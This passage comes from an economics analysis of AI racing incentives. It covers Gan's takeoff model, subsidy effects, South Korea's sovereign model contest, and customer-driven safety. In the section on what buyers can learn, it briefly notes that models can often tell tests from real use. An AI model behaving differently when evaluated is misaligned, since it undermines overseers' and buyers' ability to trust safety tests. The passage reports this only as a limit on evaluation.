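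The labs in Gan's model go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and a fixed 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Labs that put half of their computing power into capability research finish in 18 months. Labs that put in a quarter still finish in about 22 months, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the hard problems.

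A lab maximises the product of three things: the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, a discount for arriving late, and what the lab will be worth when it arrives. In symbols,

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

H is the cumulative hazard, averaged over the labs (for small values, roughly the probability of catastrophe). T is the month this lab finishes, and r is the monthly discount rate. B is the value the lab keeps no matter who wins, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

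That chance depends on the lab's head start. Each month ahead of a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity and e is the base of natural logarithms. At Gan's value for κ, 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. The contest is therefore far from winner-take-all, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

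Slowing down can reduce the hazard by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months at each level with a model that may be dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month "the value of a month". A lab accepts the delay if that value clears a hurdle, which one can work out as follows for three labs that are level with one another.

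1. Finishing a month later costs the lab 0.25 percent of its expected value through discounting.
2. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so each lab can expect 2B altogether, and the lost chance is worth 2.5 percent of that.
3. The full cost of the month is therefore 2.75 percent. In the model's main version each lab's own development produces one third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay removes only a third of what everyone's delay would remove.
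4. To make up for 2.75 percent, the value of a month across the whole industry must be three times as large, or about 8.3 percent.

For any number of labs N, the general form is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). With three labs π is one half. Gan splits the 8.3 percent into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule only the 0.25 for discounting remains.

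These are the main results when a race at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe:

| Case | Capability research, share of computing power | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
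| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The table supports both the prize argument and the crowding argument. Going from three labs to two has nearly the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. Adding a fourth lab has the same effect as making the contest twice as decisive, but only because both changes bring research to the maximum the model allows.

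The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If the labs already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. The contest and the labs' disregard for part of the hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times the weight relative to that hazard.

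### How far the numbers can carry the argument

The 7.5 percent is less of a finding than it looks, because Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and then chooses the contest sensitivity that produces that share. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, given the other assumptions, not how strong it is.

The 75 percent risk figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the results change considerably if the risk is lower. If a race at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest then explains 44 percent of the gap, down from 65, and the hazard externality explains more than half. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the assumed race no longer fits, because discounting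 and the hazard externality alone push the labs past half. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but a reader who finds them about right should give the prize less weight than it has in the main results.

The model also does not support the assumed race when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff makes each month at a given level more dangerous, so a lab that slows down gains less safety from the extra time. Without any safety learning, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

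Because the model fixes safety effort, a lab waits by doing less capability research, so the hurdle applies to testing only insofar as a month of testing also delays the lab's arrival. When Gan raises safety effort so that every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the labs raise research to 75 percent of their computing power by diverting capacity from their customers. The same safety effort under a common rule leaves a risk of 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, could lower risk but would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

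A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a regulated lab without rivals that can shift more computing power from its customers to safety. Doing this early in the takeoff lowers the risk from 75 percent to 51 percent. In this framework, safety effort therefore reduces risk substantially even when nobody slows down. Racing might look less dangerous in a model that let developers choose their safety effort, or more dangerous if they cut it.

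The labs in Gan's model also choose their pace once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can race or pause as they go, so a leader can stop and wait for safety research to catch up.

### One careful lab, and labs that publish everything

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lab that makes a milder promise, limiting itself to 10 percent research, achieves an only slightly larger share, 30 percent, of the gain from imposing that limit on everyone.

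When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is three times B, exactly the prize that Gan assumes, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown and slow down only after a large one. With a smaller prize they would speed up. This qualifies the more hopeful result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a credible commitment by one firm slows the rest.

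Full publication of research has a stronger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models and add to a single shared hazard, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

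Real open-weight releases fall well short of this. A developer that publishes a finished model usually keeps much of the research behind it private, and already has a head start when it publishes. Gan adds that published findings reach foreign rivals, which are not included in the model. China's open-weight developers may therefore compete somewhat less intensely with one another than closed developers would, but there is no reason in the model to expect them to limit their own speed.

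### What another firm brings with it

An extra firm has different effects in these models because the economists make different assumptions about the resources it brings. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it brings none, so the firms divide a fixed pool into smaller shares and safety declines. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry grows.

Gan's main version also keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given pace, regardless of the number of labs. As labs are added, each creates a smaller share of that hazard and takes a smaller share into account, which raises its hurdle. With the prize and B unchanged, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Holding the total fixed isolates the change in incentives, but it is an odd way to describe the physical danger, since a fourth lab training powerful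 models would presumably add some risk.

Gan therefore tries a second version in which every lab adds the same hazard. The discounting and hazard-externality parts of the hurdle stay at 0.75 percent. The contest part rises to 7.5 percent at three labs and then falls to about 7.2 percent at four, because a single prize matters less to a lab when many others are likely to win it. Individual labs can slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of danger.

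The right assumption depends on the country and the period. Over a year or two, the supply of advanced chips is limited, and a new developer mostly takes computing power that somebody else would have used. That is close to a fixed pool, especially in China, where developers are short of chips. Over a longer period, a new developer brings new investment, which pays for new data centres. The fixed pool then describes the industry less well, and the risk from each extra developer's own models matters more.

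### A few firms with a steep prize against many with a flat one

The number of firms and the size of the prize appear in the same formula, so they can offset each other. Two invented markets illustrate this in Gan's main version, with the same discount rate and contest sensitivity. In the first, two labs compete for a prize worth ten times what each keeps anyway. Their hurdle is about 6.8 percent a month, made up of 0.5 for discounting and the hazard externality and 6.25 for the contest. In the second, ten labs compete for a prize worth half of what each keeps anyway. Their hurdle is 5.7 percent a month, made up of 2.5 for discounting and the hazard externality and 3.2 for the contest. The two labs race harder despite having fewer rivals.

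The ordering is easy to reverse. If the ten labs compete for the prize in Gan's scenario, which is three times what each lab keeps, their hurdle is about 18 percent. Even with no prize, it would be 2.5 percent, ten times the hurdle under a common rule, because each lab counts only a tenth of the hazard. Having little to win therefore does not by itself make a fragmented market with thin margins safe.

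N in the formula is the number of developers competing for the same prize, whatever their country. If Chinese developers compete only for the Chinese market, they have their own N and probably a small prize. If DeepSeek and Zhipu are pursuing AGI, as their founders say, they are in the same race as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the same number of rivals and the same prize. Any difference in haste must then come from how much each would keep after losing, how much of the hazard each takes into account, and how likely each thinks it is to catch up.

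## What state subsidy does to the incentive

The prize argument relies on only one possible effect of state support, that a developer can survive a late release and so has time to test. But subsidies also have other effects, some of which shorten testing: they make inputs such as computing power cheaper, leave each developer with more rivals by keeping firms in the market that would otherwise have left, and reward developers for whatever the official paying them can observe.

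### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^b

safety = A × (compute for safety)^a ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while a and b measure how quickly results grow with computing power. θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable. Safety is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 means four to one, or an 80 percent chance.

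A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize of 1 and the others get nothing. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

If a subsidy lowers the price of computing power for two identical developers, both buy more, and each still wins half the time. If each uses c times as much for both safety and performance, the extra safety work multiplies its safety odds by c^a and the extra performance divides them by c^(θb), for a net factor of c^(a − θb). Cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster less likely when a is larger than θb and more likely when a is smaller.

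For example, suppose a and b are both one half and each developer quadruples its computing power, which doubles performance. A developer with initial safety odds of four to one (80 percent safe) rises to 5.7 to one (85 percent) if θ is 0.5, and falls to 2.8 to one (74 percent) if θ is 1.5. If θ is exactly 1, the odds don't change. So when safety and performance grow equally fast with computing power, more computing power reduces safety only if doubling a model's performance more than halves its safety odds.

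Real developers would also change how they split their computing power, which the example leaves out. Jensen and colleagues computed the split for many combinations of values and found that the same condition predicts the direction. They call their results robust observations, not strict mathematical proofs. They also acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does, so nobody can yet say whether the industry meets the condition.

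The model leaves out the time that testing takes. Cheaper computing lets a developer run more evaluations in a week, but delaying release by a week still sacrifices as much in sales and market position. A subsidy of this kind may make testing more thorough without making it longer. The model also assumes that the discount applies equally to spending on performance and on safety. A subsidy that pays for training runs but not for evaluation would make performance cheaper relative to safety, and developers would probably shift their spending towards performance.

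### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

A government could instead subsidise one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100 percent, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy, however, can lower safety. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a developer that values greater capability for its own sake would keep spending on performance even with no rivals left.

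The better recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If it gets much harder, subsidising the developer that is already better at producing performance is the better choice, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on it. If it does not, both developers would have invested in safety anyway, and a wider gap mainly pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When the difficulty is very high, Jensen and colleagues find that giving no subsidy is safest.

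Whether subsidising the more careful developer reduces safety depends partly on what "careful" means. If the careful developer is the one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, then subsidising it is the safer choice when the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs are close together, the subsidy often reduces safety.

If the careful developer is the one that expects to suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival is safer under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried. The careful developer will not give up much safety to keep pace, whoever gets the money. The careless one reduces safety when its rival gets a subsidy and takes more care when it gets one itself. In an invented example, the careful developer has a 95 percent chance of causing no disaster and the careless one has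 an 80 percent chance, so the chance that neither causes one is 76 percent. A subsidy to the careful developer might change the individual figures to 97 and 74 percent, which lowers the combined chance to 72 percent. A subsidy to the careless one might change them to 94 and 86 percent, which raises it to 81 percent.

This is awkward for any government that hopes to pick a responsible national champion. The leading developers all say they care about safety, and officials would struggle to tell a small difference in caution from a large one.

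### Firms that would otherwise have left

Jensen and colleagues keep the number of developers fixed, but subsidies can raise that number by stopping firms from closing. In the main version of Gan's model, a lab is less willing to accept a delay when it has more rivals. A subsidy that keeps an extra lab in business would therefore shorten testing, unless it also gives each developer more resources while the field is still small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources improve safety in that case. A subsidised company that writes factory software competes for a different prize, so it does not make OpenAI or DeepSeek hurry.

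China has a record of supporting crowded industries. Yang and Zhang point to solar panels, where many firms are struggling financially even though the country controls more than 80 percent of the supply chain. The government has sometimes stepped in to curb what it calls "excessive competition". In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

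Government venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, put $912 billion into strategic industries such as AI over a decade, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. These funds operate even in poorer regions that private investors avoid, and they tend to choose firms that have produced less software, though those firms then grow faster. This suggests that state funding starts or sustains many AI firms that private investors would have passed over. Few of these firms train frontier models, however, so the effect on competition among frontier developers is probably much smaller than one would expect from the total.

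### When the state covers losses

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of a soft budget constraint to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies kept making losses. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) later explained why a funder may find it hard to refuse to rescue a project. Once the funder has paid for half of a slow project, it can lose less money by paying for the rest than by abandoning it.

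A developer that tests thoroughly is also slow, so this kind of support could protect it. But the effect depends on which losses the state covers. In a hypothetical example, four more weeks of testing would cost a firm $50 million in sales and raise its chance of bankruptcy by five percentage points. Survival is worth $2 billion to the firm, so the added risk costs it another $100 million. Testing would save the firm $120 million in expected damages but cost it $150 million in total, so it releases without the extra testing.

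If the firm expects the state to rescue it from half of all bankruptcies, the added risk costs it only $50 million. Waiting then costs $100 million in total, and the firm tests. But if the state would also pay half of the damages after an accident, testing saves the firm only $60 million, so it releases without testing. State support therefore lengthens testing when it protects the firm against arriving late, but shortens it when it protects the firm against the consequences of an accident. A state that wants to keep a national champion alive may well offer both kinds of protection.

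A state rescue does not change the prize for winning, so a firm that cannot go bankrupt may still rush. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers expect a rescue. Yang and Zhang describe Chinese AI companies as under significant financial pressure, which fits poorly with the idea that these companies believe the state will pay whatever happens.

### Paying for what officials can see

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that paying people for measurable results can make unmeasured ones worse, because people who divide their effort between two tasks will shift it towards the one that affects their pay. An official can count model releases, benchmark scores, data centres and new companies. A month of testing that finds nothing serious may be worth doing, but it produces no result that the official can count.

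American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that Chinese provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible achievements in the industries that Beijing favours, and that they have to do so before their terms end. Provinces copy one another's successful policies and outbid one another for companies. This competition should shorten safety testing when subsidies reward releases. It could lengthen testing if the results of safety tests were public and comparable, or if officials expected an accident to end their careers, although an accident may happen after the official has moved on.

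### Funds, vouchers and city payments in China

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the best-known central scheme. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* gives its registered capital as 60.06 billion yuan, from the third phase of the state chip fund and an asset manager owned by the Shanghai government. Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that this is about $8.2 billion and that the fund is for early-stage investments. According to American Affairs, provinces usually have to commit their own money to gain access to the fund. Shanghai is the only province that appears among the sources of the registered capital, so provinces presumably contribute any matching money when the fund invests in a particular place.

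Compute vouchers are the more direct subsidy. The central planning agency encouraged them from December 2023, and they typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing time to train models. American Affairs gives these terms for four cities:

- Beijing repays 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made computing power and 30 percent for foreign.
- Shenzhen pays 50 percent for established firms and up to 60 percent for start-ups.
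- Hangzhou pays up to 60 percent, from a programme of 10 billion yuan over four years.
- Shanghai pays 80 percent of training fees, which is above the typical range.

The figures for Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai rest on press reports from 2024, and cities that compete on generosity may have changed them since.

A voucher's maximum value matters as much as the percentage of the bill it covers. Standard vouchers run from $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. At 60 percent, a firm reaches the Hangzhou limit after spending about $1.8 million on computing. A small start-up therefore gets a deep discount on every hour it rents. A frontier developer with a bill of hundreds of millions gets a fixed sum and pays full price for further computing, so the voucher does not make it cheaper to scale up. The effect that Jensen and colleagues describe therefore applies to the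 start-up and hardly at all to the frontier developer.

Hangzhou also pays 1 million yuan (about $140,000) to a company that makes its model open source, and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Testing before an open release is more valuable because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them, but the city pays for the release. The payment does not depend on the release date, so it gives a developer little reason to hurry unless the budget is about to run out. It is also far too small to affect the plans of a company like DeepSeek.

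American Affairs mentions no safety test as a condition of any of these payments. Cities do attach other conditions, such as Beijing's on the origin of chips, so officials' inability to check compliance doesn't fully explain the lack of a safety condition. China regulates algorithms through separate rules, and individual investment agreements could contain unpublished safety terms.

### How much of the bill the Chinese state pays

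These totals do not show how much any one developer received, so they cannot be used to calculate exactly what share of spending the state covered at Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. Zhipu spent roughly $420 million in the first half of 2026, judging by the sum of its revenue and loss. A voucher of the largest reported size would have covered about 0.25 percent of that, and ten would have covered less than 3 percent.

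Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has a voucher programme worth roughly $350 million a year, shared among all eligible companies. That is about 2 percent of what DeepSeek raised in a single funding round. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI from their large shopping and advertising businesses, and they are unlikely to receive money from the national fund because it focuses on early-stage companies. Alibaba may gain indirectly, since it rents out computing power that vouchers help other firms to buy.

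State investment and lending are much larger than the vouchers. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes a separate national venture fund of $138 billion for advanced technology, and the Bank of China announced plans in January 2025 to provide 1 trillion yuan of funding to the AI industry. Only the money provided on better terms than private investors would offer is a subsidy, and the totals do not show how much of it that is. Even when the state buys shares at the price private investors pay, it may have more reason than they do to rescue the company later.

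"Subsidised" therefore describes small Chinese AI companies better than the five leading developers. For those five, the vouchers are too small to cover the cost of a late release. If state support gives them time to test, it does so through shareholders who are willing to wait for returns, and most of those shareholders have not said how long they will wait.

### Public support for American developers

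The United States has no national voucher programme for AI start-ups, and American Affairs finds nothing there like the bidding between Chinese provinces. American developers receive public support mostly through government purchases and the tax system. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 180 times the largest Hangzhou voucher, but the developers must do work in return and may receive less than the maximum.

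A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research immediately. Google and Meta, which make large profits, benefit right away. Anthropic and OpenAI lose money, so they have little tax to save for now, though their rents may be lower if their data centres' owners pass on some of the benefit. Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. These tax breaks make computing cheaper, so their effect on safety depends on the condition that Jensen and colleagues identified, not on whether the recipients are American or Chinese.

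American developers might also hope for a government rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for financing its computing power, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. A company on which much of the economy's investment depends may still doubt that the government would let it fail. The prize argument's premise that only Chinese developers have state protection is therefore uncertain.

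### South Korea's elimination contest

The South Korean government makes AI developers compete for its support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national foundation models with a combined 200 billion won of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) explains that the ministry supplies graphics chips and data, grants the title "K-AI company", and eliminates groups through evaluations every six months. The original target was 95 percent of the performance of the best models from the previous six months, so it rose whenever a foreign developer released a better model.

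In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. It objected that Naver had adapted foreign models for its entry, although the rules required teams to train from scratch (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*). The ministry then offered one more place, which neither eliminated company wanted. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw limited returns for the risk (*Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The start-up Motif Technologies became the fourth team.

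The ministry announced the second-round results in August. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. The table shows each team's total (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*) beside its score on the Artificial Analysis index, an international benchmark (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

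| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Contest total (of 100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | advanced |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 | eliminated |

Motif's model scored highest on the international index, but Motif still finished last because the experts and users gave it lower marks. It filed an objection, and the ministry replied that it had settled the criteria with all four teams beforehand.

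Safety was one of seven areas in a Korean benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). If the areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points, less than the 3.2 points by which Motif missed third place. The benchmark did little to separate the four teams, which averaged 13.05 with a top score of 13.4. A team could earn some credit for care elsewhere, since LG's model won praise for reliability and risk management, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

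Unlike a race to market, the contest is more likely to reduce the share of effort that goes into safety than to bring a release forward. The ministry sets the evaluation date, so a team gains nothing by finishing early, but safety work before that date takes time away from raising its score.

LG's response to the second round suggests that benchmark scores influence where developers put their effort. Its model had the lowest benchmark result of the four. 이 (2026) reported in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG opened free access to a new version in November and said its combined score on 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. The new version supports two languages, down from ten. The benchmark figures are LG's own, and they do not show whether it did less safety testing.

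Other participants worried that teams were training for the benchmarks. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) reports industry claims that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached contestants with material that could raise particular scores. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation, but critics pointed out that a model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it. Giving safety benchmarks more weight would raise the same problem, since teams could train for those too.

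The stakes rise in the last round. Each remaining team receives about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips for the second half of 2026, at a cost of 40 billion won (about $30 million). In February 2027 the ministry will choose two winners. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that a separate frontier programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), will begin in March, and that the ministry will offer the two winners places in it first. The programme's budget is more than 100 times the cost of one team's current support.

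This support hardens a team's budget constraint, because the team can lose it at each evaluation. The ministry also changes the goals and scoring during the contest. The Segye Ilbo article *'독파모' 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports a complaint from a start-up in the contest that companies carry the whole risk of these changes. After the contest, however, two developers will each have more resources and fewer subsidised rivals at home, which is close to the arrangement that Dziuda recommended for safety. The danger is in the selection process, because the state picks the winners by having them race.

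Korean models are some way behind the frontier, so this race probably adds little danger for now. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports that the best model from the three remaining teams scored 14 on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index at the start of December, against 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same article describes a public AI service for which at least half of each provider's model use must come from models it designed and trained in Korea, and the government will not pay for any use of foreign models. Public money therefore comes with firm conditions on a model's origin, but the contest's scoring rules, as Kim and Money Today describe them, include no minimum score for safety.

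## Whether customers pay developers for safety

The subsidies described so far pay for computing power, releases and benchmark scores, but customers might pay for safety. A company that loses data or reputation when a model fails should be willing to pay more for one that fails less often. If customers can identify such models, a developer gains sales by testing. Competition strengthens this incentive because dissatisfied customers can switch to another developer, whereas a monopolist loses only those who would rather have no model at all.

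In the invented example of the four-week test, customers could pay enough to make the firm wait. Waiting loses the firm $200 million in sales and lowers the expected harm by $600 million. Suppose the firm bears a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and fines, its customers bear a quarter, and strangers bear the rest. Testing then saves the firm $60 million, and its customers would pay up to $150 million more for the tested model. The total of $210 million slightly exceeds the lost sales, so the test is worthwhile. If customers believe only half of the claimed improvement, they pay up to $75 million more, and the firm releases early. With the $10 billion prize added, no payment from customers could make the firm wait.

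### Competition among the firms that build on a model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer, the provider, whose customers are several competing firms that build products on its AI model. The firms might be travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The paper does not model competition among developers. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost and the provider loses nothing directly.

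1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b/(safety training)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. The firm benefits from both its own training and the provider's, but the provider's data fit the firm's task less well.

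A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It ignores its rivals' losses, so it trains more than it would if the firms coordinated to maximise their combined profit. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas give 53 percent more training than under such coordination.

Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the training behind each product by 17 percent, as long as the firms still do some of it themselves. Each firm sells less when there are more competitors, so it gains less from a lower cost per unit.

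The provider gains from safety only through the access fee. A safer model saves the firms money, and the provider obtains part of that saving, but never all of it, when it bargains over the fee. It invests more when it has more customers, because the same training benefits all of them and each pays for it. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and produces data that transfer moderately well, it does about a quarter of the training that would maximise combined profit.

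If the provider charges by the token (a unit of text the model processes), the proportion in the five-firm example falls to about 18 percent. A per-token charge raises a firm's cost per sale, which hurts the firm more when its rivals sell close substitutes, so the firm concedes less in bargaining. Fiercer competition among customers can therefore weaken the provider's incentive.

Extra training by the provider may not make the final product safer. As long as the firms do some training of their own, they cut it back enough to cancel whatever the provider adds. A legal minimum for the finished product raises safety whenever it exceeds what firms would have chosen, though a very strict one may lead them to stop using AI.

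Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and concludes that safety investment would stay the same while fees fell. In this sketch, customers pair up with a provider before it chooses its safety training, so no provider can attract customers with a safer model. Tsoy therefore does not test the argument that competition between developers makes them more careful. The analysis as a whole covers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

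### What a buyer can find out

Unlike the firms in this model, real buyers often do not know how much safety they are getting. The economist George Akerlof showed in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer the same price for both, and the owners of good cars may stop selling. A developer that spends an extra month on testing has a similar problem if its customers cannot see the result.

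A business can try a model before buying it, but a trial mostly reveals common failures. If a model makes a serious error once in every 100,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing one. A business that then uses the model for 10 million tasks a year should expect about 100 such errors. It will learn from these errors and may switch to another model, but it cannot learn this way about a disaster that has not yet happened.

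A developer's own test results tell a buyer only part of what they need to know about a model's safety. Models can often tell tests from real use, so the buyer has reason to trust even an honest report less.

How much buyers care about safety probably depends on who they are. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) expect governments and businesses to be more risk-averse than consumers. They see large gaps in what consumers know, and risks that fall on people other than the buyer. AI that a developer uses only internally is even harder for outsiders to monitor. Gertz and Kilcrease base these judgements on interviews and a workshop, and do not measure what anyone pays for safety. They recommend stronger transparency so that customers and investors can act on what they learn, and they want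 governments to demand safe products when buying AI.

### A race in which unsafe products lose every customer

Even well-informed customers may not prevent a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two developers over two periods. Each can release its product immediately or spend the first period beta-testing it. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe. An unsafe product causes an accident and leaves the market, and a rival with a safe product then gets all the customers. But a developer that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later.

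The condition for a race is simplest when beta tests detect every unsafe product. It compares two quantities:

loss from releasing early = λL − (1 − λ)

gain from a head start = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

λ is the probability that a product is unsafe, and L is what an accident costs the developer, measured in multiples of the profit that a sole seller of a safe product earns in one period. k is the share of the market that the first developer keeps, δ is the weight on the second period, and ρ measures how closely the safety of the two products is linked, from 0 to 1.

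If the gain exceeds the loss, both developers release early, even though both would earn more if both tested. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the loss, both test.

Suppose each product has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, an accident would cost ten times a period's profit, the two periods count equally, and ρ is one half. Releasing early then loses 0.1 on average. If the first developer keeps 65 percent of the market, its head start is worth 0.13 and both rush. At 60 percent it is worth 0.086, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. At 55 percent it is worth 0.043, and both test. In this example, a fairly small advantage from being first is enough to cause a race.

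The middle case assumes that two developers that release together each take half the customers and half the liability, so early release looks less costly when the rival does it too. This is reasonable for small accidents that become more frequent as sales grow, but less reasonable for a single catastrophe.

Developers are more likely to race when their technologies are similar, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too. Each developer then expects a rival in the second period and values a head start more. When beta tests are poor, however, similarity can instead lead each developer to wait for the other to release and reveal whether their shared approach is safe. Waiting can reduce the developers' joint profit, but it benefits society when accidents do enough damage to other people and the two periods count about equally.

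Choi and colleagues propose first setting the developer's liability at the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is what consumers gain for each dollar of profit. If an accident does $60 billion of harm and C is 2, the right liability is $20 billion, which is lower than the harm because the developer also ignores the benefits that consumers get. This brings the developers' joint interest into line with society's but does not stop them racing each other, so the second step is to reduce the advantage of being first and make the technologies more varied, for example through public support for open-weight models and more computing power for universities. If these measures are too weak, the economists think direct regulation such as the European Union's AI Act may be justified.

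The model assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, so it does not apply well to the proposal to support open weights. It also includes only two developers and leaves out spending on safety, so it does not show whether a third developer would make the race worse.

### Losses to customers and losses to strangers

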